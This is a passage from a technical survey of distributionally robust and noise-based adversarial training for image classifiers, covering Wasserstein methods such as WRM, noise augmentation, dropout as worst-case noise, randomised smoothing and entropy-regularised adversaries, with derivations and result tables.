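By duality, this is the same as training against the worst distribution when the adversary pays λ/2 times the squared Wasserstein distance of order 2. With λ fixed, the algorithm can attack the images one at a time:

1. Draw an image from the training set and set δ to zero.
2. Take several gradient steps in δ that increase the loss minus the penalty. The experiments use 15.
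3. Take an ordinary gradient step on the weights at the altered image.

Unlike PGD, the attack has no projection and no random start. Its budget is the mean squared distance that the images moved, which is known only after the attack.

### Why a high price makes the inner problem easy

Suppose the loss is smooth, meaning that its input gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Along any straight line, the loss then curves upwards by at most L, while the penalty curves upwards by exactly λ. If λ is greater than L, the loss minus the penalty curves downwards everywhere by at least λ − L, which makes it strongly concave. It therefore has a single peak, and gradient ascent cannot get stuck anywhere else.

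Ascent also reaches the peak quickly. A gradient step of size 1/λ replaces δ with ∇ℓ(z + δ; θ)/λ, where ∇ℓ is the input gradient. Since the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, each step cuts the distance to the peak by a factor of at least λ/L. With λ = 2L, 15 steps cut it by a factor of more than 30,000.

For example, the loss ln(1 + e⁻ˣ) for a single input x has curvature of at most 1/4. With λ = 1/2, an input at x = 2 has moved by −0.24 after one step and −0.29 after two, and it settles at −0.31. An input at x = 0, on the decision boundary, moves by −1.69. With λ = 0.1, the condition fails. An ascent from x = 4 stops after moving 0.22, where the loss minus the penalty is 0.02, without reaching a second peak almost 10 units away, where the value is 1.00.

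Strong concavity also makes the argument from Danskin's theorem valid. The worst perturbation is now unique and ascent can find it to any accuracy, so the gradient at the altered image is the gradient of the robust loss. Sinha and colleagues prove that training approaches a point where this gradient is zero, at the same rate as ordinary training on a non-convex loss. An imprecise inner search adds an error that does not depend on the number of training steps.

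### The certificate

The duality formula takes a minimum over λ, so any single λ gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Sinha and colleagues turn this into a certificate for new data. With high probability, for every ε and every λ,

worst expected loss within W₂ distance ε of the population ≤ λε²/2 + average penalised maximum on the training set + sₙ,

where sₙ allows for sampling error. The bound is tightest when ε is the root mean square distance that the attack moved the training images. In the toy example with λ = 1/2, the inputs at 0 and 2 move by a root mean square distance of 1.21, and their average loss rises from 0.41 to 1.01. No distribution within 1.21 of those two points can have a higher average loss.

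The sampling term is the weak part of the bound. It shrinks like 1/√n but grows like the square root of the number of weights, and the paper acknowledges that it may be too large for security-critical use. The paper's plots omit it. The paper also gives a more practical version that applies the duality bound directly to a set of test images, which removes the sampling term but covers only those images. Because the order-2 adversary is stronger than the ordinary one, this version also bounds the ordinary adversarial risk on those images. It still requires the exact inner maximum, and therefore a λ above L.

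### What WRM scored

On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with smooth activations. Their penalty made the inner problem strongly concave for 98% of the training images. All the methods compared kept at least 99% accuracy on unaltered images, and their method, WRM, made the fewest errors under PGD attacks. When they halved the penalty, more than 10% of the images lost strong concavity and the methods became harder to tell apart. WRM did worse than networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks when the perturbations were large. These tests used 15-step attacks and predate AutoAttack, so they are weak evidence by current standards.

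The second experiment was a control task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. During training, the adversary shifted each new state of the system to lower the reward, with a penalty for larger shifts. The table shows how many steps the agents lasted, out of a maximum of 400, when the physics changed after training.

| Change after training | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
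|---|---|---|
| None | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

The gains are large, and the robust agent even learned faster in the original environment. But the only comparison is with an agent that had no robust training.

### The main objection

The condition that makes WRM solvable also weakens its adversary. At the peak, δ equals the gradient divided by λ, so raising λ shortens the perturbation. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues argue that a λ high enough to guarantee strong concavity keeps the altered images so close to the originals that the method is nearly ordinary training. Nobody knows L for a large network. Even for the simpler constant that limits how fast the output changes, loose upper bounds reach about a million for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. At useful values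 of λ, which are far below L, the inner problem again has many peaks.

Sinha and colleagues likewise say that WRM is a heuristic against large perturbations, as the other methods are. The guarantee also excludes ReLU networks, because their gradients jump at kinks and no finite L exists. It does not cover the ℓ∞ distance used in the standard benchmarks either, because a squared ℓ∞ penalty does not add curvature in every direction.

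### Learning the price during training

*A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) develops distributional versions of plain PGD training, TRADES and MART. The TRADES and MART losses compare the prediction on the altered image with the prediction on the original, so the framework represents each example as two copies of the image plus the label. The adversary can move the first copy at a finite transport cost, but moving the second copy or changing the label has infinite cost. If moving the first copy farther than ε also has infinite cost, the framework reduces to the standard methods.

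The framework also learns λ. After each batch, the algorithm changes it by

λ ← λ − η( ε − average transport cost in the batch ),

where η is a small step size. If the images moved too little, λ falls and the next perturbations grow. All the images affect λ, so in principle they share a budget.

The attack starts from uniform noise and takes sign steps, like PGD. After each step, it pulls the image back towards the original instead of projecting it onto the ball, and the strength of the pull depends on λ. The transport cost rises steeply outside the ball but stays finite, so perturbations can go slightly past the boundary. Bui and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 with a WideResNet. AWP, in the last row, perturbs the weights as well as the images during training.

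| Base method | Unaltered images, standard | Unaltered images, learned λ | AutoAttack, standard | AutoAttack, learned λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.93% | 84.60% | 52.12% | 52.98% |
| TRADES | 85.70% | 84.93% | 53.82% | 54.45% |
| AWP | 85.57% | 85.51% | 53.91% | 54.40% |

The gains under AutoAttack are small but appear in all three rows. Under an ℓ2 attack of the Carlini–Wagner type, they range from 1.5 to 6.5 points. The reported gains on MNIST are much larger. At radius 0.4, beyond the training radius of 0.3, TRADES kept 0.6% accuracy and its distributional version kept 94.5%. But that figure comes from PGD alone, which can overestimate robustness when gradients are obfuscated.

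The soft boundary itself seems to improve accuracy by helping the search find better perturbations. A shared budget probably does not explain the improvement. By the end of training, 78% of the changes to colour values were larger than ε but none was larger than 1.1ε, so the adversary was hardly moving budget between images. A slightly larger radius explains at most part of the improvement. Raising the radius in ordinary PGD training from 0.031 to 0.034 increased accuracy under PGD from 46.0% to 46.7%, while the learned λ gave 48.9%.

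WRM did not reach reasonable accuracy in the same group's experiments.

### Attacking with a shared budget

Bai, He and colleagues, in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023), pointed out that even the papers that trained against distributional shifts had tested their networks with per-image attacks. They built an attack that spends a shared budget, using the approximation for small radii in which the worst-case loss rises by ε times an average of the gradient norms. For order 2 and ℓ∞ distances between images, each step is

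δ ← δ + α · (‖g‖₁/Υ) · sign(g),

where g is the image's input gradient and Υ is the root mean square of ‖g‖₁ over the whole data set. A projection then brings the data set as a whole back into the Wasserstein ball. Each image moves in proportion to its gradient norm, as in the earlier two-point example at order 2. At order infinity the factor ‖g‖₁/Υ disappears, which leaves FGSM for one step and PGD for several.

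This Wasserstein PGD needs a loss other than cross-entropy, which has its largest gradients on images that the network already gets badly wrong. With cross-entropy, the attack would use its allowed perturbation on those images, where it cannot cause any more errors. Bai and colleagues modified AutoAttack's ratio of logit differences so that it is zero for every misclassified image.

The theory makes weaker assumptions than WRM does, since the loss may change at any bounded rate and its gradient may be discontinuous. But the approximation is accurate only for small radii, and the attack is not guaranteed to find the worst distribution.

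### Fine-tuning with a Wasserstein version of TRADES

Two years later, the same group built a training method on this attack in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025). They replaced the per-image adversary in TRADES with a Wasserstein adversary of order 2. Because Υ depends on the whole training set and changes with every weight update, they estimate it from a random tenth of the images. Each batch then gets a share of the budget in proportion to its gradient norms, and the attack takes 20 steps within the batch.

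Training from scratch this way would take a lot of computation, so they fine-tuned five already robust networks for at most 20 epochs on 40,000 original CIFAR-10 images. Each cell gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning. Both attacks use radius 8/255.

| Original training data | Unaltered images | PGD, per image | Wasserstein PGD, shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (TRADES, 2019) | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
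| CIFAR-10 only (2024) | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Extra photographs | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| 20 million generated images, 200 epochs | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
| 20 million generated images, 2,400 epochs | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

Before fine-tuning, the attack that shared its budget across images lowered the networks' accuracy by 14 to 18 points more than the per-image attack did. Fine-tuning recovered some of this loss for every network but lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Accuracy under the per-image attack rose for the two networks previously trained only on CIFAR-10 and fell for the three trained on more data.

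The split probably depends more on the data than on the objective. A network trained on 20 million images can get worse when fine-tuned for 20 epochs on 40,000 of them, as Bai and colleagues suggest. They report no control run that fine-tunes with ordinary TRADES for the same time, so some of the gains in the first two rows may come from further training. The settings matter too. For the network in the fourth row, a lower learning rate gave 57.46% under the shared budget and lost only 0.7 points under the per-image attack.

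### The training loss and the robust error can disagree

All these methods train on cross-entropy, while robust accuracy counts errors. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) asked when the worst-case loss ranks networks in the same order as the worst-case error. They proved that the two rankings are guaranteed to match only if the loss is a constant, which may depend on the label, plus a fixed penalty for wrong predictions, and cross-entropy does not have this form.

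Training on the worst-case cross-entropy can favour a classifier that is always wrong over one that is always right. Suppose there are ten classes, but every image in the data set is a cat. A classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 0.11 and every other class slightly less, whatever the input, is always right and no perturbation can fool it, yet its cross-entropy is 2.21. A second classifier that gives "cat" 0.49 and "dog" 0.51 is always wrong, but its cross-entropy is only 0.71. Le and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every radius and every order, and they found a pair of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the more robust one had the higher worst-case cross-entropy.

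The result holds at order infinity, which covers PGD training, and the same mismatch exists with no perturbation at all. It is therefore not an argument against shared budgets in particular. Because it allows any classifier and any data set, it also doesn't tell us how often training goes wrong in practice.

To cause the most errors within a shared Wasserstein budget, an adversary should start with the images nearest the decision boundary and push each one just past it. Suppose four images are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 radii from their nearest misclassified points. The squared distances are 0.25, 1, 2.25 and 4, and the order-2 budget for four images is 4. The adversary can fool the first three using 3.5 of the budget, then use the remaining 0.5 to move an eighth of the fourth image's weight. The error is 78%, whereas a per-image attack limited to one radius would fool only the first two images.

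For each image, the attack moves towards the most likely wrong labels until the prediction changes, then repeatedly halves the last step to find a point close to the decision boundary. It then uses a linear programme to choose which of these moves to make within the shared budget. On one CIFAR-10 network with 84.59% accuracy on unaltered images, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 55.54% at the usual per-image radius. With a shared order-2 budget of the same radius, Wasserstein PGD reduced it to 46.71% and the new attack to 25.19%.

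Wasserstein PGD therefore greatly overstates robustness to shared-budget shifts, at least on that network. The shared-budget column in the fine-tuning table also uses this attack, so those gains may be real but need retesting with the stronger attack.

### Brenier maps

In September 2026 Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues studied the case that WRM's guarantee doesn't cover, in which λ is low and the inner problem has many peaks. Separate ascents then get stuck on different peaks, so they can use more transport than necessary. In their example, the attack moves two points, (−1, 1) and (1, −1), to (2.17, 1.98) and (−3.96, −2.00) respectively. Swapping the two destinations leaves the losses the same but lowers the sum of squared distances from 36.6 to 28.0, so the attack's original solution was not optimal.

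An optimal attack leaves no such savings, whether from swapping two destinations or from rearranging many. The mathematical name for this property is cyclical monotonicity. It does not make the inner problem easy, but it rules out many bad solutions. The paper offers two ways to use it:

- Multi-start particle ascent lets the images in a batch share what they find. After each round of gradient ascent, every image switches to whichever destination in the batch gives it the highest loss minus penalty, and ascent continues from there. Several images may choose the same destination.
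- The second method trains another network to produce all the perturbations. Its design makes every altered image the gradient of a convex function, evaluated at the original image. Such maps are always cyclically monotone. Brenier's theorem, a classical result on optimal transport, shows that the cheapest order-2 map between two distributions has this form when the starting distribution has a density.

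They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with each method and tested them at ℓ2 radius 0.5.

| Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-style, hard ball | 90.05% | 50.26% | 659 s |
| Separate ascents with a penalty, as in WRM | 90.08% | 48.86% | 1,320 s |
| Network adversary without the convex design | 89.46% | 44.27% | 11,051 s |
| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.39% | 54.47% | 3,612 s |
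| Network adversary with the convex design | 91.41% | 57.71% | 4,037 s |

The convex design gains 7.5 points over PGD-style training and is also more accurate on unaltered images. The gain seems to come from the structure of the map, since a freely chosen network (third row) did worst. On images with blur, weather effects and other common corruptions, the new methods did better than ordinary training, while PGD-style training did worse.

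All the scores are far below the 87.28% that the best public model reaches at this radius. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues did not aim for a record and left out the usual additions, so the gain might shrink in a stronger training recipe. Wasted transport also predicts robustness poorly outside the two new methods, since the baseline with the most wasted transport slightly outperformed PGD-style training under AutoAttack.

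### The effect on ordinary robust accuracy

Training against a shared budget has no consistent effect on accuracy under per-image attacks. The reported changes range from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7.5, and the largest gain comes from a single paper. There is no sign that training against the stronger adversary has to reduce robustness to per-image attacks. How well a method solves the inner problem seems to matter more than the budget. The methods in the last four rows of the table above all penalise squared distance, but their scores under AutoAttack differ by more than 13 points.

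None of these methods needs random noise. WRM starts at the image itself and moves it to a single point. Bui and colleagues' framework uses a random start, and the fine-tuning method begins by slightly perturbing the network's weights or resetting its last layer, but this randomness isn't part of the distributional problem they solve. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tested two methods that add noise to the adversary's problem through an entropy term. These scored 49.61% and 50.37% under AutoAttack, about the same as PGD-style training, and took more than nine times as long to train.

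## Random noise without an adversary

Noise augmentation, the simplest use of noise in training, has no adversary. The algorithm adds a random vector η, usually Gaussian or uniform, to each image and trains on the result. This is N-FGSM without the attack, and it solves

min over θ of E over z and η of [ ℓ(z + η; θ) ].

### What the noise adds to the loss

Suppose the coordinates of η are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². For small noise, a second-order expansion gives

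ℓ(z + η; θ) ≈ ℓ(z; θ) + g·η + ½ ηᵀHη,

where g is the input gradient and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the input. Now average over the noise. The term g·η vanishes because the noise has mean zero. The last term is half the sum of all the products Hᵢⱼηᵢηⱼ. Products of two different coordinates average to zero because the coordinates are independent, and each ηᵢ² averages to σ². This leaves

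E[ ℓ(z + η; θ) ] ≈ ℓ(z; θ) + (σ²/2) tr(H).

The trace tr(H) is the sum of the second derivatives along the coordinates. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has variance ε²/3, so the coefficient of tr(H) is ε²/6. *PRISM* (2026) derives the same kind of expansion for Gaussian noise on a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text.

If the loss is linear around an image, zero-mean noise doesn't change it on average, however steep the slope, while an attack of radius ε adds ε times the dual norm of the gradient g. If the loss is curved, halving a small radius roughly halves the extra loss from an attack and quarters the average extra loss from noise.

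The trace can also be negative when the loss curves downwards around a training image. Training with noise would then seem to favour a network whose loss has small peaks at its training images.

### Bishop's result

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, dealt with this problem for squared error. Take a network with a single output y(x), a target t and the loss ½(y − t)². The expansion then adds

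(σ²/2) E[ ‖∇y‖₂² + (y − t)∇²y ],

where ∇y is the gradient of the output with respect to the input and ∇²y is the sum of the output's second derivatives. The first term is never negative. The second has no lower limit, so the whole expression makes a poor training loss.

Bishop showed that the second term is negligible at the minimum. Without noise, the best network outputs the average target for each input. Small noise shifts this best output by an amount of order σ². At each input, y − t therefore averages to something of order σ², and since the term already has a factor of σ² in front, it is of order σ⁴ overall. What remains is

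(σ²/2) E[ ‖∇y‖₂² ],

a penalty on how fast the output changes with the input. Penalties on squared derivatives are known as Tikhonov regularisation.

The argument holds only when the noise is small, the data set is large, and the network is flexible enough to output the average target. It also describes only the end of training, since the second term can matter before training reaches the minimum. In ReLU networks, the second derivatives are zero inside each linear region, and all the curvature of the output is in the kinks between regions, which an expansion around a single point misses.

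For cross-entropy with two classes, Bishop's penalty is σ²/2 times the average of ‖∇y‖₂²/(y(1 − y)), where y is now a probability. In terms of the logit a that produces y, the quantity being averaged equals y(1 − y)‖∇a‖₂². The factor y(1 − y) is 0.25 when y is 0.5 and about 0.01 when y is 0.99. The penalty on steep logits is therefore small when the network is confident, which may be one reason why training on noise gives so little protection against attacks.

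Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the analysis to noise in the hidden layers as well. For noise on the input, their main term is

(σ²/2) tr(JᵀH_L J),

where J holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, and H_L holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. This is the part of the trace that would remain if the network were linear, and it is never negative for squared error or cross-entropy. Camuto and colleagues also trained networks on SVHN with the penalty in place of the noise, and the test loss followed nearly the same path. They checked that the main term outweighs the remainder only at the start of training, so the approximation may be worse later on.

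### The mean and the maximum

Noise training lowers the mean loss over a ball, and adversarial training lowers the maximum. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, an attack could do far more damage than noise of the same size. If the loss is linear with the same slope s in every coordinate, the worst perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, a full sign step, raises the loss by 3,072εs.

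Now draw the perturbation uniformly from the same ball. Each coordinate changes the loss by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation εs/√3. The standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of coordinates:

√3,072 × εs/√3 = 32εs.

A typical draw therefore changes the loss by about 1% of the worst-case increase, and half the draws lower it. An increase of even a tenth of the worst case is 9.6 standard deviations above the mean, and fewer than one draw in 10²⁰ reaches it. FGSM achieves the full worst-case increase with one gradient computation.

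*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that linear classifiers with d-dimensional inputs withstand uniform random noise about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived the factor for other norms. For noise in an ℓ∞ ball, it is of order ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, where w is the classifier's weight vector. In 3,072 dimensions, this ratio is about 55 if all the weights have the same size and about 44 for a typical random w. It is 1 if the classifier uses a single coordinate, because an attack then can't combine small changes across many coordinates. Their theorem also covers networks whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the image, and its predictions were accurate for the deep image classifiers they tested.

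Noise and attacks also reach different parts of the ball. In *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (2019), Araujo, Meunier and colleagues ran PGD at ℓ∞ radius 0.031 on a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ2 attacks. The perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 1.64, close to the distance of 1.71 from the centre of the ball to a corner. Uniform noise in the same ball has a typical length of 0.99, so training on it gives a network almost no examples that resemble the attack.

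Random directions can fool a classifier with a much smaller perturbation if an attacker can search for the best combination of them. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers an attacker limited to combinations of m randomly chosen directions. For a linear classifier with d input dimensions, the smallest successful perturbation is then about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest one overall. With 31 directions on CIFAR-10, about 1% of the 3,072 dimensions, it is only about ten times as long.

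### When noise is the worst case

*Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (Blanchet, Kang and colleagues, 2020) shows a case in which training on random noise amounts to training against a worst-case distribution. Dropout sets each input to zero with probability q and divides the surviving inputs by 1 − q, which keeps the average of each input unchanged. The paper describes a game in which dropout is the most harmful noise available.

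A statistician chooses the weights β of a model, and an opponent called nature chooses how to corrupt the data. Nature multiplies each input xⱼ by a random factor ξⱼ and may choose any distribution for each factor, under these rules:

- Every factor lies between 0 and 1/(1 − q).
- Every factor has an average of 1.
- The factors are independent of one another and of the example.

The statistician's model has to be a generalised linear model, such as linear, logistic or Poisson regression. Such a model depends on the inputs only through the weighted sum u = β·x. Apart from scaling and terms that do not involve β, its loss is Ψ(u) − yu, where Ψ is convex. In logistic regression, Ψ(u) = ln(1 + eᵘ).

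The theorem shows that dropout noise is nature's best response to every choice of weights. Minimising the worst-case loss is therefore the same as minimising the loss under dropout. The proof changes one factor at a time:

1. Fix the example, the weights and every factor except ξⱼ. The sum u is linear in ξⱼ and the loss is convex in u, so the loss is a convex function f of ξⱼ.
2. Between 0 and 1/(1 − q), a convex function never rises above the straight line that joins its two end values. The average of f is therefore at most the average height of this line.
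3. The average height of a line depends only on the mean of ξⱼ, which is always 1. The upper limit is therefore q·f(0) + (1 − q)·f(1/(1 − q)) for every distribution nature may choose.
4. Dropout noise reaches this limit, because it uses only the two end points and its mean of 1 fixes their probabilities at q and 1 − q.
5. Since the factors are independent, nature can replace them with dropout noise one after another, and no replacement lowers the average loss.

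For example, in logistic regression with one input, q = ½ and u = 2 in favour of the correct class, the loss is 0.127 without noise. It averages 0.201 if the factor is uniform between 0 and 2, and 0.356 under dropout.

Nature gains from randomness here only because the factor's average is constrained. Without that constraint, it could choose any factor between 0 and 2, and in this example it would always choose 0, for a loss of 0.693. A Wasserstein ball of order infinity imposes no such constraint, so the adversary gains nothing from randomness there.

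The same argument applies to added noise. Suppose each input can receive any independent, mean-zero noise between −ε and ε. The most harmful such noise for these models is −ε or +ε with equal probability. Uniform noise over the same range is less harmful, so training on it does not solve this robust optimisation problem, even for logistic regression.

In linear regression, dropout adds a penalty proportional to

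q/(1 − q) · Σⱼ βⱼ² E[xⱼ²],

where q/(1 − q) is the variance of a dropout factor. This is Bishop's kind of penalty, and it is exact because the output is linear in the inputs.

Dropout's training loss is an upper bound on the loss under every distribution that nature could produce from the training data. Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge that the true distribution is generally not among these. They therefore make q shrink like 1/√n, so that the dropout loss exceeds the true loss with a chosen probability. In simulated regressions with 10,000 samples and a target of 90%, the dropout loss exceeded the true loss in 90% of runs, compared with 49% when they chose q by cross-validation.

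### What fails for a deep network

Step 1 of the proof fails for a deep network. The inputs pass through non-linear hidden layers, so the loss is no longer a convex function of a weighted sum of the noisy inputs. If the loss is highest at ξⱼ = 1 and falls on both sides, for example, Nature's best response is to add no noise. Cross-entropy does not help, because it is convex in the logits but the logits are not linear in the inputs.

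The result also holds for dropout in the last hidden layer if the output is a generalised linear model of that layer's units. One can then treat those units as the inputs, and dropout is again the worst noise of its kind. Blanchet and colleagues could not find a general result for noise on the network's inputs. They give only a heuristic argument for squared error, which assumes the noise is so small that each hidden unit responds almost linearly.

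### Probabilistic robustness

Noise can also serve as a test. The probabilistic robustness of a network on an image is the share of random perturbations that leave its prediction correct:

P over δ from ν of [ the network classifies x + δ correctly ],

where ν is a stated distribution, such as uniform noise in the ball of radius ε. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, presents the chance of failure under random perturbations as a more practical measure than the worst case. It suits a camera with a noisy sensor better than a system that someone is trying to fool. A network can be correct on 99.9% of random perturbations and still have an adversarial example in the same ball, in which case robust accuracy counts the image as a failure.

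Robey turns this measure into a training goal that lies between the average and the worst case. The network has to be right on most perturbations but may fail on a small share. Robey argues that requiring the network to be right on every perturbation is too conservative and lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

### Randomised smoothing

Probabilistic robustness measures a fixed network, and training noise stops when training ends. Randomised smoothing uses noise at test time to build a new classifier from an existing network. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the aim as certifying this smoothed classifier rather than the original one.

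The standard certificate, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, follows from how a Gaussian distribution overlaps with a shifted copy of itself. Suppose the network gives the most common label with probability p, above one half, when the noise has standard deviation σ. An attacker who moves the image by a Euclidean distance r also moves the centre of the noise by r. The probability of the label can then fall, but never below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as

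r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With σ = 0.25, it is 0.32 for p = 0.9 and 0.58 for p = 0.99. In practice, one estimates p from a finite number of noisy copies and uses a lower confidence bound, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

If the label is correct, p is the network's probabilistic robustness under Gaussian noise. Noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 13.9 in 3,072 dimensions, about 43 times the certified radius at p = 0.9. Here too, resistance to long random perturbations gives resistance only to much shorter adversarial ones. Smoothing also usually relies on noise training, because the network has to recognise very noisy images. But the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the same network run once on a clean image.

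Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, study networks that draw fresh noise for each query at test time and return the resulting answer without taking a vote. For Gaussian input noise with standard deviation σ, their theorem implies that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of answers to two images a distance r apart is at most r²/(2σ²). This limits how much an attack can change the distribution of answers, but it doesn't show that the answers were right before the attack.

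### Noise training compared with adversarial training

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 229 networks, seven data sets and 13 training methods. The table shows its results for a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give probabilistic robustness under uniform noise of the stated ℓ∞ radius, averaged over the images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

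| Training | Unaltered images | Noise, 0.03 | Noise, 0.08 | Noise, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 76.19% | 47.07% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 90.92% | 70.48% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.32% | 99.41% | 96.22% | 85.32% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 97.89% | 94.85% |

PGD training has the highest probabilistic robustness at every radius, although it never trains on plain noise. It also keeps 46.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, while training on uniform noise leaves almost none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training provides probabilistic robustness as a by-product, but that training for probabilistic robustness does not provide adversarial robustness. They suggest there may be little practical need for methods that target only probabilistic robustness.

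This conclusion depends on leaving out the images that a network gets wrong without any noise. The reason for excluding them is that a network that is consistently wrong is not robust. That is reasonable, but counting those images as failures would also address it. Multiplying the columns gives the approximate share of all test images that a network gets right under noise. At radius 0.08, this is 90% for Gaussian noise training, 86% for uniform noise training and 82% for PGD training. At 0.12, it is about 80% for both Gaussian noise training and PGD training, but only 66% for uniform noise training. For someone who expects random noise and no attacker, noise training is at least as good as PGD training over most of this range. It is also much faster, taking 3 seconds per epoch compared with 30 for PGD training.

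Training with Gaussian noise probably does better than training with uniform noise because Gaussian noise is stronger. At the same nominal radius, every network in the comparison did worse under Gaussian noise than under uniform noise.

Robey's approach did not match adversarial training in these tests. It minimises the average loss over the most harmful share of random draws. The resulting network had 98.67% probabilistic robustness at radius 0.03, lower than the networks trained with either kind of noise in the table. Its accuracy was 33.45% under 20-step PGD but 0% under a margin-based Carlini–Wagner-type attack, which suggests that its gradients were obfuscated.

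A hybrid method searches for the adversarial example with the largest misclassified region around it and trains on that example. It reached 86.35% accuracy on unaltered images and 44.01% under AutoAttack. Its probabilistic robustness was slightly higher than that of PGD training, but it took 160 seconds per epoch.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026), which proposes training on sampled perturbations, reports results for a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy under PGD was 0.01%, as one would expect after catastrophic overfitting. Under random noise of scale 0.1, its probabilistic robustness was still 88.88%, compared with 49.82% for ordinary training and 95.26% for PGD training. The experiments include no network trained on plain noise.

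## Adding an entropy term to the adversary's problem

Training on plain noise fixes the distribution of perturbations in advance, while adversarial training assumes the most harmful perturbation. An entropy term connects the two by letting the adversary choose any distribution of perturbations, but penalising it more the further that distribution is from a given noise distribution.

### The log-exponential formula

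Fix an example z and the weights θ, and write ℓ(δ) for the loss at z + δ. The reference noise ν is a distribution of perturbations, for instance uniform on the ball of radius ε. The adversary chooses another distribution Q, and its penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(Q ‖ ν) = E_Q[ ln( Q(δ)/ν(δ) ) ],

where Q(δ) and ν(δ) are probability densities. The divergence is zero if Q equals ν and infinite if Q can produce perturbations that ν cannot. If ν is uniform on the ball and Q is uniform on a thousandth of its volume, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

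With a temperature τ as the price per unit of divergence, the adversary solves

max over Q of { E_Q[ ℓ(δ) ] − τ KL(Q ‖ ν) }.

The highest value it can reach is

τ ln Z, where Z = E_ν[ exp(ℓ(δ)/τ) ],

and only the Gibbs distribution G reaches it, whose density is

G(δ) = ν(δ) exp(ℓ(δ)/τ) / Z.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Take logarithms in the definition of G and rearrange. This gives ℓ(δ) = τ ln Z + τ ln( G(δ)/ν(δ) ).
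2. Average both sides over any Q and subtract τ KL(Q ‖ ν). The density of ν cancels, which leaves E_Q[ ℓ(δ) ] − τ KL(Q ‖ ν) = τ ln Z − τ KL(Q ‖ G).
3. The last divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if Q = G.

For example, suppose there are two possible perturbations, with losses of 0.1 and 2.3, and ν gives each a probability of one half. At τ = 1, the Gibbs distribution gives the worse one a probability of 0.90. The expected loss rises from 1.20 to 2.08 and the penalty is 0.37, so the value is 2.08 − 0.37 = 1.71.

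With cross-entropy loss and τ = 1, exp(ℓ) = 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. The value of the adversary's problem is then ln E_ν[1/p], so a single draw with a very small p can dominate it. Noise training averages −ln p instead, so such a draw affects it much less.

The argument requires Z to be finite but makes no assumption about the shape of the loss. WRM's penalty guarantees a unique solution only if its coefficient is large enough. With an entropy penalty, the best Q is unique at every positive temperature, because the expected loss is linear in Q and the divergence is strictly convex in Q. The problem remains difficult, because an algorithm now has to average over a distribution that may concentrate near the highest point of the loss, instead of finding that point.

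### What the temperature does

Take a loss that is linear in a single input, ℓ(δ) = ℓ(0) + sδ, with δ between −ε and ε and uniform reference noise. With u = sε/τ, the integral gives Z = exp(ℓ(0)/τ) · sinh(u)/u, so the entropy-regularised value exceeds the loss at the original input by

τ ln( sinh(u)/u ).

If slope times radius is 1, the worst perturbation adds 1 to the loss and plain noise adds 0 on average.

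| Temperature τ | Added value | Rise in expected loss under G | Penalty paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

At high temperatures, an expansion of the logarithm explains the numbers:

τ ln E_ν[ exp(ℓ/τ) ] ≈ E_ν[ ℓ ] + Var_ν(ℓ)/(2τ).

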